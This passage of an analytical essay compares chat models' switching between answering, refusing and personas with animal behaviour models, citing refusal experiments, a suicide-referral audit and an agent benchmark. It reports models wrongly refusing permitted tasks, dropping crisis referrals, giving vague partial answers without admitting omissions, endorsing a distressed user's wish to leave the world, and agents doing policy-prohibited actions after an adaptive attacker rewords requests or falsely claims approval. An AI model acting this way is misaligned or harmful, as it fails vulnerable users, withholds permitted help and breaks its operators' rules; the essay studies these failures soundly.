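In these trials, the model had just refused and the user had also made a concession, and either could have affected the next reply. Jordan therefore added a condition in which the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. The small request was then no longer a concession, so this condition is a cleaner test of the effect of a past refusal. In another condition, the model first answered a harmless factual question about the same kind of institution. The table gives the percentage of small requests that each model answered.

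| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated large request | After the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 32.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 37.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 |
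| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 12.0 |

The figures for unrelated requests come from a second run, in which the rates for direct questions were within 2.1 points of those shown here.

If refusing tends to persist, a model that has just refused an unrelated request should be less likely to answer the next one. Five models were 12 to 31 points less likely to answer after such a refusal. But Opus 5 was about 17 points more likely to answer, and Opus 4.5 about 11 points. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 showed no clear change.

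One kind of hysteresis shared by all chat models can't explain both directions. Suppose answering leads refusing by $m$ on average, with the same random variation as in the earlier dithering example. Without an earlier turn, the chance of an answer is $\Phi(m)$. After a refusal, refusing gets a bonus of $b$, so the chance is

$$\Phi(m - b)$$

If the bonus $b$ is zero or more, this chance can't exceed $\Phi(m)$, and it falls as $b$ grows. In the second run, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 26.2% to 0.3%, which requires a bonus of about 2.1. Opus 5 rose from 27.2% to 44.0%, which requires a bonus of about −0.5, a penalty for the mode it was just in. We could give every model its own bonus and let some be negative, but then we couldn't use the theory to predict how a new model would behave.

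A separate bonus for each model wouldn't be enough either, because the effect depends on the request. Jordan repeated the experiment with prompts from public test sets that had drawn mixed replies. Most of these prompts asked for something usable. On them, an unrelated refusal lowered the rate of answers for every model with at least 20 prompts, including Opus 5. The Opus 5 result is imprecise because it rests on 30 prompts with one reply each, but it shows no sign of the increase found with the opinion requests.

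All nine models became less likely to answer after answering a harmless question, which also conflicts with a simple theory of persistence, since that theory predicts they would become more likely to. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer rate fell to 0.7% after it answered a question and to 0.3% after it refused one, so its drop may be a reaction to having any earlier turn.

To test whether a mode persists, we should compare a past refusal with a past answer, because comparing a refusal with an empty history mixes the effect of refusing with the effect of having a history. Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini were far more likely to answer after refusing than after answering, which is the opposite of what persistence predicts. Only GPT-5.6 Sol differed by more than two points in the predicted direction. Topic still confounds this comparison, because the harmless question was on the same topic as the final request and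 the refused one wasn't. Jordan points out that the experiment lacks a harmless question on an unrelated topic.

Jordan suggests that models stay consistent with what they said when refusing. A model that declines to call a ranking objectively correct can still give an opinion without contradicting itself. If it declines to write harmful instructions, its reason for refusing also applies to a shorter set. This would explain why every model answered more often after refusing the larger version of a request than after refusing an unrelated one, although the difference was only 0.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Jordan based this explanation on the results and didn't test it by changing the wording of the refusals.

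Some of the refusals were also incomplete. Opus 5 refused the larger request outright in 57.5% of conversations, and in others it supplied much of the ranking. It then answered the small request 42.3% of the time after an outright refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise. Part of the jump to 65.8% may therefore have occurred because the model kept answering once it had started, or because those topics were easier. When Jordan kept only the outright refusals and compared results within the same request, the gain was still 27 to 34 points, depending on how the conversations were weighted.

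All of these results come from one family of opinion requests and from the models as their companies ran them in August 2026. They show that a past refusal can push a later reply in either direction, but the effect sizes may not apply to other requests.

### When the earlier cue stays in the transcript

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) uses the word hysteresis for a related effect on factual answers. A user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then told the model to ignore this and answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman compared the probability the model then gave to the wrong answer with the probability it gave in a conversation without pressure.

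Across seven open models and two sets of 500 questions, the gap averaged 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. It varied widely, with Mistral 7B at 0.66 on the harder questions and Qwen2.5 7B at only 0.01 on questions about common misconceptions. Neutral histories produced almost no gap, so the length of the conversation wasn't the cause. Mentioning the wrong answer had a smaller effect than having a user argue for it.

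Shnaidman then gradually removed the user's pressure from the five cases with large gaps. The gap averaged 0.46 with all the pressure in place, 0.41 without the most insistent turn, 0.28 without the two most insistent turns, and zero with no pressure left.

When Richman and colleagues stopped stimulating a mouse's thirst neurons, the artificial thirst ended and only the mouse's own state could keep it drinking. But when a user withdraws a claim, the claim stays in the transcript, and the model reads it again each time it replies. The cue never really returns to its starting level, so the gap is better described as carry-over. The histories also included the model's own wrong answers, so Shnaidman couldn't tell whether the models were still yielding to the user or staying consistent with those answers.

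Models sometimes stick to what they have already written. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that models working as agents copy their earlier responses as if these were examples to follow, and copy more when the history is longer. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models keep to their earlier reasoning about as closely when it is bad as when it is good. This tendency would make anything that depends on the earlier text persist, including mode, but both papers study tasks, not persona or refusal.

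Even in tasks, earlier text doesn't always keep a model in its previous mode. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) examined models that kept returning to the same outputs while revising their work. The researchers removed the earlier drafts and feedback but kept the current draft and the latest report on it. Across nine combinations of model and task, this changed how often the models escaped the repetition by anywhere from −60.6 to +36.0 percentage points. The history apparently kept some models stuck, while others needed it to avoid repeating themselves.

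The effect may also be small when a user asks for something new. Huang and colleagues found that a model's earlier replies were most useful for follow-up questions. For new, self-contained requests in the same conversation, the two models they examined replied about equally well with or without them. However, this study too measured the quality of the replies, not the model's mode.

### Commitment within a single reply

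The best evidence that an early choice fixes a later one comes from within single replies. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models that write out reasoning before they answer. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning for every prompt, then five answers from each piece. A program scored the answers from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for full and specific compliance.

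Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning. So for many prompts, whether the model would refuse wasn't fixed before it started to reason.

To find when the result became fixed, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model continue from there ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, the variation among the continuations fell sharply near the start of the reasoning. In many cases it almost vanished after one sentence.

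Very similar sentences could lead to opposite results. One prompt asked for instructions on committing identity theft with stolen credit cards. When the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average score over 15 continuations was 0.98. When it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the average was 0. The researchers supplied these sentences, so the change in wording caused the difference in refusals. The same openings had broadly similar effects on another small model trained on the same larger model's output.

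This resembles a particle near the top of the ridge. A small random push sends it into one of two hollows, where it stays. The chance choice of a few words acts as the push. But the model stays in its mode because of text it can read, and the two sentences suggest different speakers. One is written from the point of view of someone who wants to know how to commit the crime, and the other from that of someone who has received a request. A model could treat the opening as evidence about who is speaking and continue accordingly, without anything like a bonus for its current mode.

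Early commitment isn't universal, either. Yamaguchi and colleagues traced it on 32 prompts per model, chosen from those where results varied widely across different reasoning but hardly at all when the reasoning was the same. On prompts that a model always refuses, there is no early choice to find. In the same test on GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety rules before answering, the variation in results fell more gradually as the reasoning went on.

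The contrast with Jordan's results may arise because the model's own words are the most recent text in the transcript while it writes a reply, whereas a user message comes between the old mode and the next reply. If so, inserting a user message after the first sentence of reasoning should weaken the commitment, even if the message adds no information about the request.

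## Switching at the wrong time and failing to return

Counting a model's switches doesn't show whether it switched at the right moments. We can look for four errors that animals also make.

- Leaving a mode while its cause remains. A bird stops watching a cat that is still in the garden. A chat model refuses to help a user read his wife's private messages, then agrees when he simply asks again.
- Staying in a mode after its cause has gone. The bird is still hiding an hour after the cat has left. The model still talks like a pirate after the user has ended the game and asked about a tax form.
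- Switching on an irrelevant cue. The bird flees from a falling leaf. The model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program because of the word "kill".
- Failing to resume after an interruption. The bird breaks off building its nest to chase a rival and never finishes the nest. A user pauses a practice interview in French to ask what one word means, and the model answers but never goes back to the interview.

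### When a switch counts as an error

A model may be right or wrong to refuse five times in a row. If the user has only repeated her request, the reason for refusing still holds. If she showed after the second refusal that the account she wants to access is hers, the last three refusals are errors. The replies could be the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs a standard independent of the replies.

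Suppose that, given what the model could know at that point, continuing in the current mode is worth $V_c$, changing to a rival mode is worth $V_r$, and the change itself costs $k$. Switching is justified if

$$V_r - V_c > k$$

A model leaves a behaviour too early if it switches when the difference between the two values is smaller than $k$, and stays too long if it doesn't switch when the difference is larger. A cue is irrelevant if it changes the model's behaviour without changing either value. A model that fails to resume its earlier behaviour is staying too long in the one that interrupted it.

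Marshall and colleagues took the values from a simulated animal's food and water deficits. For an office assistant, they could come from the company's written policy. When a user is in distress, there may be no agreed values.

We should also judge a switch by what the animal or model could know at the time. If being caught by a hawk is 1,000 times as bad for a bird as a needless flight, the bird should flee whenever the chance of a hawk is above 1 in 1,000. Nearly all its flights will then be from leaves and shadows, but the rule will still be good. Similarly, one needless refusal doesn't show that a model's rule for refusing is bad. To judge the rule, we would need to know how often the model refuses needlessly and how much harm the rule prevents.

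Animals may also persist because deciding uses resources. *Interrupting behaviour* (2018) models a foraging animal that loses some reward each time it decides what to do. An animal that could commit to an activity but break off at a sign of danger made far fewer decisions than one that couldn't break off, and gained more reward. The advantage disappeared once each decision took away so much reward that both animals did best to rest all the time. A chat model saves little computation by committing to a mode, but holding a goal while watching for reasons to drop it is still useful.

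### What animals do after an interruption

In Houston and Sumida's feedback model, the length of an interruption helps to decide whether the animal resumes. Suppose a bird has been eating, and its food deficit is 8, its water deficit is 9 and the feedback from eating adds 3 to its drive to eat. It keeps eating, because 11 is more than 9. If something now stops it from eating and the feedback fades by about 10% a second, its drive to eat after $t$ seconds is

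$$8 + 3e^{-0.1t}$$

This falls below 9 after about 11 seconds. If the bird can return to its food before then, it eats; otherwise it drinks. We have to assume that the deficits hardly change in so short a time.

In *Top-down regulation of ingestive behavior fragmentation*, Qi, Krull and colleagues (2026) studied what determines whether a mouse pauses during a bout of eating or stops eating altogether. They recorded activity in a brain pathway from the hippocampus to the mammillary body. The activity was low while a mouse was eating and high between bouts. Sometimes it rose for a few seconds during a bout, when the mouse looked around or moved and then went straight back to its food. When the activity rose and stayed high, the bout was over.

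The time from one brief interruption to the next followed the same distribution as the time from the last interruption to the end of the bout. Qi and colleagues infer that the same kind of event causes both the interruptions and the end of the bout. In their model, each event is a push of random size. A small push interrupts the bout, and one large enough to carry the mouse over the ridge between two stable states ends it.

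To test this, the researchers stimulated or inhibited the pathway with light. Neither changed how often interruptions occurred. Stimulation increased the share of interruptions that ended an eating bout, which made bouts shorter, and inhibition did the reverse. The mice ate the same amount in total. The researchers then frightened mice with an expanding dark disc, which resembles an approaching predator, before giving them food. These mice also ate in shorter bouts, but because they had more interruptions. The share of interruptions that ended a bout stayed the same.

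If events occur at a rate $r$ and a share $q$ of them end the bout, the average bout lasts

$$\frac{1}{rq}$$

If a distraction comes every ten seconds and a quarter of distractions end the bout, bouts last 40 seconds on average. Doubling either the rate of distractions or the share that end the bout cuts this to 20 seconds. So a chat model that keeps falling out of a role might be easily distracted or might be bad at returning, and we couldn't tell which from the length of its bouts. An evaluator would have to count distractions and returns separately.

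Richman and colleagues' mice switched more often after longer pauses, but the mice decided how long each pause lasted. Other things may therefore have differed between long and short pauses, so the study can't show that a longer pause makes a return less likely. For a plain chat model, the length of an interruption has to be measured in turns or words, not hours. An experimenter could insert one, five or twenty unrelated questions midway through a practice interview and count how often the model returns to the interview. If models behave like the bird, they should return less often after more questions.

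### Reconsidering a goal when something interrupts it

Bryson's latch, which has separate thresholds for starting and stopping an activity, causes a new problem when something interrupts the activity. If a monkey needs five more seconds of grooming to be satisfied when its partner walks off, a strict latch might make it spend five minutes pursuing another partner.

Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching*, add a third threshold that matters only after an interruption. Each activity has a level $E$, which falls steadily and rises while the animal performs the activity. The thresholds are $\delta \le \psi \le \varphi$, and the rule is:

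1. If $E$ falls below $\delta$, the animal starts to want the activity.
2. It goes on wanting the activity until $E$ reaches $\varphi$.
3. If something interrupts the activity and $E$ is already above $\psi$, the animal stops wanting it. If $E$ is below $\psi$, it still wants the activity.
4. At every step, the animal does the most important thing that it currently wants.

If the thresholds are 200, 225 and 300, a monkey that loses its partner at a level of 290 gives up grooming and does whatever matters most now. If it loses its partner at 210, it looks for another one. Without an interruption, it keeps grooming until it reaches 300. Setting $\psi$ equal to $\varphi$ gives the strict latch, and setting all three thresholds equal gives no latch.

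The researchers tested the rule on five simulated animals that had to eat and drink to survive, and could groom and explore in the time left over. In the first simulated world, food and water were as far apart as possible, and the researchers controlled the number of interruptions. The table shows how many of 5,000 steps an average animal spent eating, drinking, grooming or exploring, excluding travel to those activities. The flexible latch in the table has $\psi$ equal to $\delta$.

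| Interruptions per activity | Strict latch | Flexible latch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,498 | 3,498 |
| 1 | 2,627 | 3,195 |
| 3 | 1,493 | 2,906 |
| 5 | 1,028 | 2,666 |

Animals without a latch managed only 886 steps, even with no interruptions, because they dithered between food and water and never groomed or explored. Animals with the strict latch did almost as badly with five interruptions. They never explored, while those with the flexible latch spent 1,222 steps exploring.

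When $\psi$ equals $\delta$, the animal reconsiders at every interruption, however far it has got. This setting did at least as well as any higher one, so the third threshold was unnecessary. The animal can forget its latch when interrupted and check its priorities again.

In a second world, food and water were scattered at random and ran out, so interruptions arose naturally. With the widest gap between the starting and stopping thresholds, the flexible latch again did better (2,697 steps to 2,131). With the narrowest gap, the flexible latch made no significant difference, presumably because there was little commitment to give up. Lowering the starting threshold far enough in the first world made it possible for the animals to starve. With one interruption per activity, some animals with a strict latch then died, but none with a flexible latch did. With more interruptions, some animals with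 a flexible latch also died, but far fewer than with a strict latch.

The first world favours giving up, however, because an interrupted animal couldn't stay where it was and had to travel to another source to continue. A chat model can return to an interrupted interview in its next sentence, so it should probably resume much more often than these animals did. The advice to check after an interruption whether the old goal still matters does apply to chat models.

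A chat model would also need an equivalent of $E$. Eating reduces an animal's food deficit by a known amount, but giving a suicidal user the number of a crisis line may not reduce the danger at all. The model has to infer whether it did from what the user writes next.

### When a suicidal user declines outside help

In September 2026, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues) tested this situation in 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. A simulated user first disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. The user declined again after each reply that contained a referral, up to ten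 times. A referral meant any suggestion to contact a person or service outside the conversation, including a passing mention of a crisis line. After the first reply without a referral, or after the tenth refusal, the user asked to talk about something else and made ten remarks about medieval history.

Every conversation contained a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. After that, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, and 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal.

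After the change of topic, 53.6% of conversations contained a new referral. The table's first two columns of figures show percentages of conversations, and the last column shows percentages of replies between the first refusal and the change of topic.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of topic | Replies that asked about the user's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
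| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 99.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 | 78.7 | 97.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0 | 82.7 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 1.3 | 83.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 58.7 | 90.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 100.0 |

Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both gave up the referral quickly, but Opus 5.5 usually came back to it and DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never did. So how readily a chatbot drops something doesn't predict whether it will return to it. This resembles the result in mice, where the rate of interruptions and the chance of resuming could change separately.

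The two measures aren't equally strict, though. One reply without a referral ended the count of refusals, while a referral in any of the eleven replies after the topic changed counted as a return. If each of those replies had a 12% chance of containing a referral, about three-quarters of conversations would contain at least one. A chatbot with the same 12% chance after each refusal would keep referring through an average of 0.14 refusals, compared with 0.01 for Opus 5.5. That suggests Opus 5.5 became more willing to mention outside help once the user stopped declining it. But scoring errors could explain a difference this small. A second judge model found referrals in some replies that the first had scored as having none, and correcting for this raised some chatbots' averages by up to 0.21.

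Gemini 3.7 Flash had also written more referrals by the time the topic changed, usually eleven compared with one for Opus 5.5. Models tend to repeat what they have already written, so some of Gemini's returns may be repetition.

How serious the disclosure was had only a modest effect on how long the chatbots kept referring. The average was 3.01 refusals after passive thoughts and 4.27 after a stated intention to act. It had a much larger effect on whether they came back to the subject, which they did in 40.0% of conversations after passive thoughts and 68.4% after a stated intention. For the same chatbot, the odds of a return were about ten times as high after a stated intention. (The raw percentages give odds only about three times as high, because they mix chatbots that nearly always returned with others that hardly ever did.)

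This roughly matches flexible latching, under which the chatbot should return to the danger after the user changes the subject if the danger was serious and nothing has been said to reduce it. But we don't need a latch to explain the result, because the disclosure was still in the transcript, and a more alarming disclosure is a stronger cue.

Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five of the chatbots, and in all five cases the newer version gave up sooner. In both OpenAI pairs, the newer version held out about half as long on average. The changes in the two Claude pairs were tiny because the older versions already gave up almost at once. The researchers don't know why the newer versions gave up sooner. But the newer versions weren't consistently worse at returning to the referral. GPT-6 Sol returned to it slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5.5 did so more often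 than Opus 5.

Whether the chatbots in the audit left a mode while its cause remained depends on whether we define the mode as recommending outside help or as responding to a crisis. Opus 5.5 dropped the referral to outside help but asked about the user's safety in every reply after a refusal, so it was still addressing the subject of suicide. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but rarely asked whether the user was safe.

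There is also no agreed standard for how long a chatbot should keep urging a user to seek help. The researchers find it hard to justify giving up after the user refuses once, but they don't think repeating the advice is enough, and they say nobody has tested which kind of continued engagement best helps people seek help. They point to suicide-prevention training for laypeople, which teaches them to find out what is keeping a person from getting help. Only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked about this. The chatbots that gave up sooner also more often presented themselves as the user's source of support, whereas the training aims to connect the person with others.

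The exact figures may not hold for someone using a consumer app. The user in these conversations had no history and declined in the same words each time, and the researchers used the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that such apps may have.

### Refusals that later give way

A written policy gives evaluators the standard that the audit lacked. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents that used software tools for tasks such as sharing files. In each scenario, a policy determined what the agent was allowed to do, and what was allowed could change during the conversation, for example when an approval expired. Another model played an attacker that tried to get the agent to do something prohibited. It adapted to each reply, and after a refusal it might reword the request or claim that a manager had already approved it. The conversations averaged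 14.7 turns.

The researchers looked at runs in which the agent first refused and counted how often it later did the prohibited thing anyway.

| Model | Refused at first, % of attacks | Later gave way, % of those refusals | Did the prohibited thing, % of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 27 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36 | 47 | 41 |
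| Mistral Large 3 | 20 | 60 | 58 |

A run counted as a failure only if the policy still prohibited the action when the agent carried it out, so the reason for refusing still applied in every failure. These failures are the clearest evidence that chat models sometimes leave a mode while its cause remains.

It is less clear that the agents failed to persist in refusing. An agent that believes a false claim of approval may think it no longer has a reason to refuse. Its mistake is then about the facts, and a stronger tendency to keep refusing would help only by making it slower to accept real approvals too. The attacker's ability to adapt did matter. When the attacker couldn't see the agent's replies, Haiku 4.5 took the prohibited action in 25% of attacks instead of 41%, and Opus 4.6 in 1% instead of 4%.

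If refusing made further refusals more likely, we might expect agents to do the prohibited thing less often in runs that began with a refusal. All 13 models did it more often in those runs than in attacks overall, although the two rates were nearly equal for Mistral Large 3. This is evidence against strong persistence, but it isn't decisive. Some attacks may have ended before reaching the prohibited request, for example, which would lower the overall rate.

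Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. GPT-5.6 Sol refused and then took the prohibited action in 4% of attacks, but it took prohibited actions of any kind in only 2%. The figures for three other models have the same problem. The two figures may come from different sets of runs, or one may be wrong. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary. A discrepancy of this size can't explain the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, but the order of the strongest models means little.

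The same benchmark comes closest to testing for switches on an irrelevant cue. It pairs some attacks with a permitted version that keeps nearly everything except the prohibited element. In one pair, the user asks the agent to send a confidential report either to an outsider without approval or, in the permitted version, to an authorised colleague. A model that reacted to the word "confidential" would refuse both. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 6% of the permitted versions, compared with 16% for Opus 4.6 and 32% for Mistral Large 3.

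But every model refused the twins one percentage point less often than permitted tasks in general. If a resemblance to prohibited requests caused these refusals, the models should have refused the twins more often. So these models refuse too much, but the figures don't suggest that an irrelevant cue is the reason. The figures should also be read with some caution, because Llama 3.3 70B is reported to have completed 98% of the twins and wrongly refused 9%, which adds up to more than 100% even though each run could have only one outcome.

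### A floor under the assistant persona

Nobody seems to have tried flexible latching on a chat model. Lu and colleagues tested a different remedy, activation capping, which keeps a model from moving too far from its default assistant persona. With $v$ for the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ for the lowest position allowed on it, the operation is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

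Suppose an activation has two numbers, only the first measures closeness to the assistant, and the floor for that number is 4. An activation of (2, 5) becomes (4, 5), while (6, 5) stays the same. Ordinary steering would add the same amount to both activations.

The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions of 912,000 replies, some by the default assistant and some in other roles. That value is close to the assistant's own average. Applying the floor in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful replies to prompts with a harmful persona by nearly 60%, without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors and picked the best ones using these same tests, so the result may be somewhat weaker on new prompts. None of the tests measured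 how well the models could still write fiction or play a harmless character.

The researchers also replayed a few long conversations with the floor in place. In one, a user had told Llama that they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else, and later that they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama had drifted from the assistant persona, as it often did in therapy-like chats, and endorsed the idea. With the floor, it recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. The researchers don't claim that the new replies were the best possible.

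In another conversation, a model returned without help. Qwen was told to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and it gave unethical advice in that role. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader might do research. Over several such requests, Qwen moved back into the assistant's usual range, even though the instructions to play the broker were still in the transcript. It then refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs. With the floor, Qwen still accepted the role, but from the start it refused the harmful requests or offered legal alternatives.

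Capping and flexible latching correct different errors. Capping applies a floor at every token and keeps no record of what the model was doing before, so it can't leave the model stuck in an old mode. But it also can't bring the model back to an interrupted interview, or to a danger the user mentioned ten turns ago. It would probably do little about the cases in BLINDSPOT where models stopped refusing, because an agent can accept a false claim of approval while behaving like a normal assistant. It also applies equally whether the user asked for a villain in a story or the chatbot has slowly become a bad companion.

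A flexible latch would, in principle, treat those two users differently, because it would check at each interruption whether the reason for the current mode still held. (A router that chooses a model for each message reassesses even more often, but it keeps no mode between messages.) The latch's check would be harder for a chat model than for Rohlfshagen and Bryson's animals, which could read their own energy levels exactly. A chat model would have to judge from the conversation whether a user is still in danger or whether an approval is real, and if it judges badly, checking more often will give it more chances to drop a mode it should have kept.

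## Behaviour that serves neither side of a conflict

Two skylarks in the middle of a fight may suddenly peck at the ground as if they were feeding. Pecking neither drives off a rival nor helps the bird escape. Ethologists call this a displacement activity, meaning behaviour that seems out of place given what the animal does just before and after. *Displacement Activities and Arousal* (Delius, 1967) lists three situations that produce it: a conflict between drives, frustration of the act an animal was working towards, and a physical obstacle.

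Chat models sometimes reply without either helping or clearly refusing, which looks similar to animal behaviour that serves neither side of a conflict. For example, a user asks a model playing a smuggler how to get a real parcel past customs, and it replies with two paragraphs about trying to be helpful within its guidelines. If conflict between answering and refusing causes such replies, the animal research should help predict when they occur.

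### Spillover and disinhibition

Tinbergen and Kortlandt described displacement independently in 1940. In Tinbergen's explanation, two strong drives block each other, and the energy that neither can use spills over into another activity. In *An interpretation of the "displacement phenomenon"* (1959), Bindra rejected this kind of explanation as vague and ad hoc. Such a theory is hard to test because nobody can observe the energy except through the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

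Van Iersel and Bol, who studied terns, proposed disinhibition instead. A tern brooding its eggs rarely preens, because brooding inhibits preening. If an alarm makes the drive to escape about as strong as the drive to brood, the two drives inhibit each other, and brooding no longer inhibits preening as much. Even a weak tendency to preen can then make the bird preen.

The terns were most likely to preen in a conflict when the two drives were close to a certain ratio. If one drive far exceeded the other, preening became much less likely, even when both were strong. Male sticklebacks show the same pattern. While a female is visiting, they sometimes fan with their fins, as they do when caring for eggs, and they do it most when their tendencies to attack and to court her are balanced.

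Spillover could explain this too, since evenly matched drives should block each other best. Better evidence against spillover is that terns preened more in the rain in every situation, including conflicts. This fits the view that displaced preening has its own causes and is merely released by conflict, because wet feathers shouldn't matter if it ran on energy from brooding and escape. The evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide, since it comes from observing birds in changing weather.

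Disinhibition doesn't explain every case. Hungry hens preen when they find their food dispenser blocked, although no second drive seems to oppose their hunger. Delius offered another explanation after stimulating 202 places in the brains of gulls. Of the 37 places that produced preening, 49% also produced yawning and 54% relaxation, compared with 4% and 10% of the other places. Delius suggested that conflict and frustration raise arousal, and that preening belongs to a system that lowers it. Nothing in a plain chat model obviously corresponds to arousal, so disinhibition is easier to apply to these models.

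Displacement also differs from two other responses to conflict because it expresses neither drive, as when a bird pecks at the ground. In a compromise movement, the animal shows both drives at once. *Types of Hostile Display* (Moynihan, 1955) describes threat displays in which a bird's drives to attack and to escape are both strong enough to be visible. In rapid alternation, the animal switches between the drives, as when a bird lunges, retreats and lunges again.

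### Where a third kind of reply should appear

Suppose again that answering has a pull of 5 while the pull of refusing rises from 0 to 10. The weaker pull cancels an equal amount of the stronger one, and the remainder suppresses any reply with a smaller pull. A third kind of reply has a pull of 1, so it appears when the other two differ by less than 1, which is when the pull of refusing is between 4 and 6. Below that range the model answers, and above it the model refuses. Third replies should therefore be most common when the two pulls are balanced.

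In the earlier example with a bonus for the current mode, the model kept doing what it had been doing over this same range, so persistence and displacement predict different replies to the same borderline requests. Disinhibition also predicts that a passing mention of the model's guidelines in an earlier message would act like the rain, making the model talk about them more often, especially if it already tends to do so in conflicts.

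Talk about the model's own rules is the closest match to pecking at the ground, if nobody asked about them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) defines "partial compliance" as a reply that seems cooperative but stays vague or incomplete, without admitting that it leaves anything out. This is closer to a compromise movement, because it gives something to each side. Generic advice, such as telling the user to check the customs rules of the destination country, may also be a compromise. Incoherent text produced by steering is a poor match because it isn't a recognisable activity, and changing answers during reasoning is alternation.

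### The 86-turn conversation

The conversation Lee coded looks like a good place to search for displacement, because one of the three coding categories is talk about the model's own role. Lee was also the user, and the conversation was in Korean. The model readily analysed the market for hiring start-ups but declined to judge its own provider, saying it had no access to internal documents. Normal answers dominated until about turn 30. Refusals and talk about the model's role then became more frequent as questions about sensitive subjects accumulated.

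Lee's formula for the raw tendency to refuse, which we can call $R$, depends on the difference between policy pressure $A$ and competence $C$. Talk about the model's role has a formula of its own:

$$P_{\text{talk}} = f(C)\,\sigma\big(\alpha(|A-C| - \tau_A) + \gamma(R - \tau_R)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The two $\tau$s are thresholds, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how much the gap and the tendency to refuse matter. The factor $f(C)$ is close to 0 for a model too weak to sustain talk about itself and close to 1 for a capable one. Refusing and answering then divide the remaining probability:

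$$P_{\text{refuse}} = (1-P_{\text{talk}})R, \qquad P_{\text{answer}} = (1-P_{\text{talk}})(1-R)$$

If $P_{\text{talk}}$ is 0.4 and $R$ is 0.5, the model refuses 30% of the time and answers 30% of the time.

The term $|A-C|$ makes this nearly the opposite of displacement. For a capable model with $\alpha = 1$ and $\tau_A = 2$, and without the $\gamma$ term, the chance of talk is 12% when pressure and competence are equal and 88% when they differ by 4 in either direction. Restoring the $\gamma$ term with the signs Lee assumes doesn't produce a peak at balance, because talk still becomes more likely as pressure rises above competence.

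Yet Lee describes this talk as emerging near a transition, when pressure and competence are in tension. The evidence is that in turns coded as talk, the fitted probability of talk was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, not close to 1. But those values follow from how Lee set the constant that controls how smoothly the gap changes. Lee chose it to make this probability average about 0.5, and acknowledges that the choice was interpretive. The fit also had to estimate 86 hidden values of the gap from only 86 labels. Another term in the code pulls the average gap towards zero, so if the gap is positive late in the conversation, it more or less has to be negative earlier.

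The questioning is a bigger problem. The sessions involved one commercial model and one user, who kept pointing out contradictions and demanding explanations. Lee also selected sessions partly because they contained prompts asking the model to describe its role. At turn 80, for example, Lee asked what purpose a fictional "Model-Z" with the same record of behaviour would seem to have, and the model replied with six points. Those points answered the question, so they are not an example of behaviour that serves neither side of a conflict.

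The equations are only descriptive, so these objections mainly concern what others might build on them. The labels could still be useful in a study where the user never mentions the model's rules.

### Replies that training rewards

A simpler explanation is that developers train models to give partial or redirected answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. The model first learned from examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Further training then rewarded each reply by

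$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the reply is and $s$ is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1.

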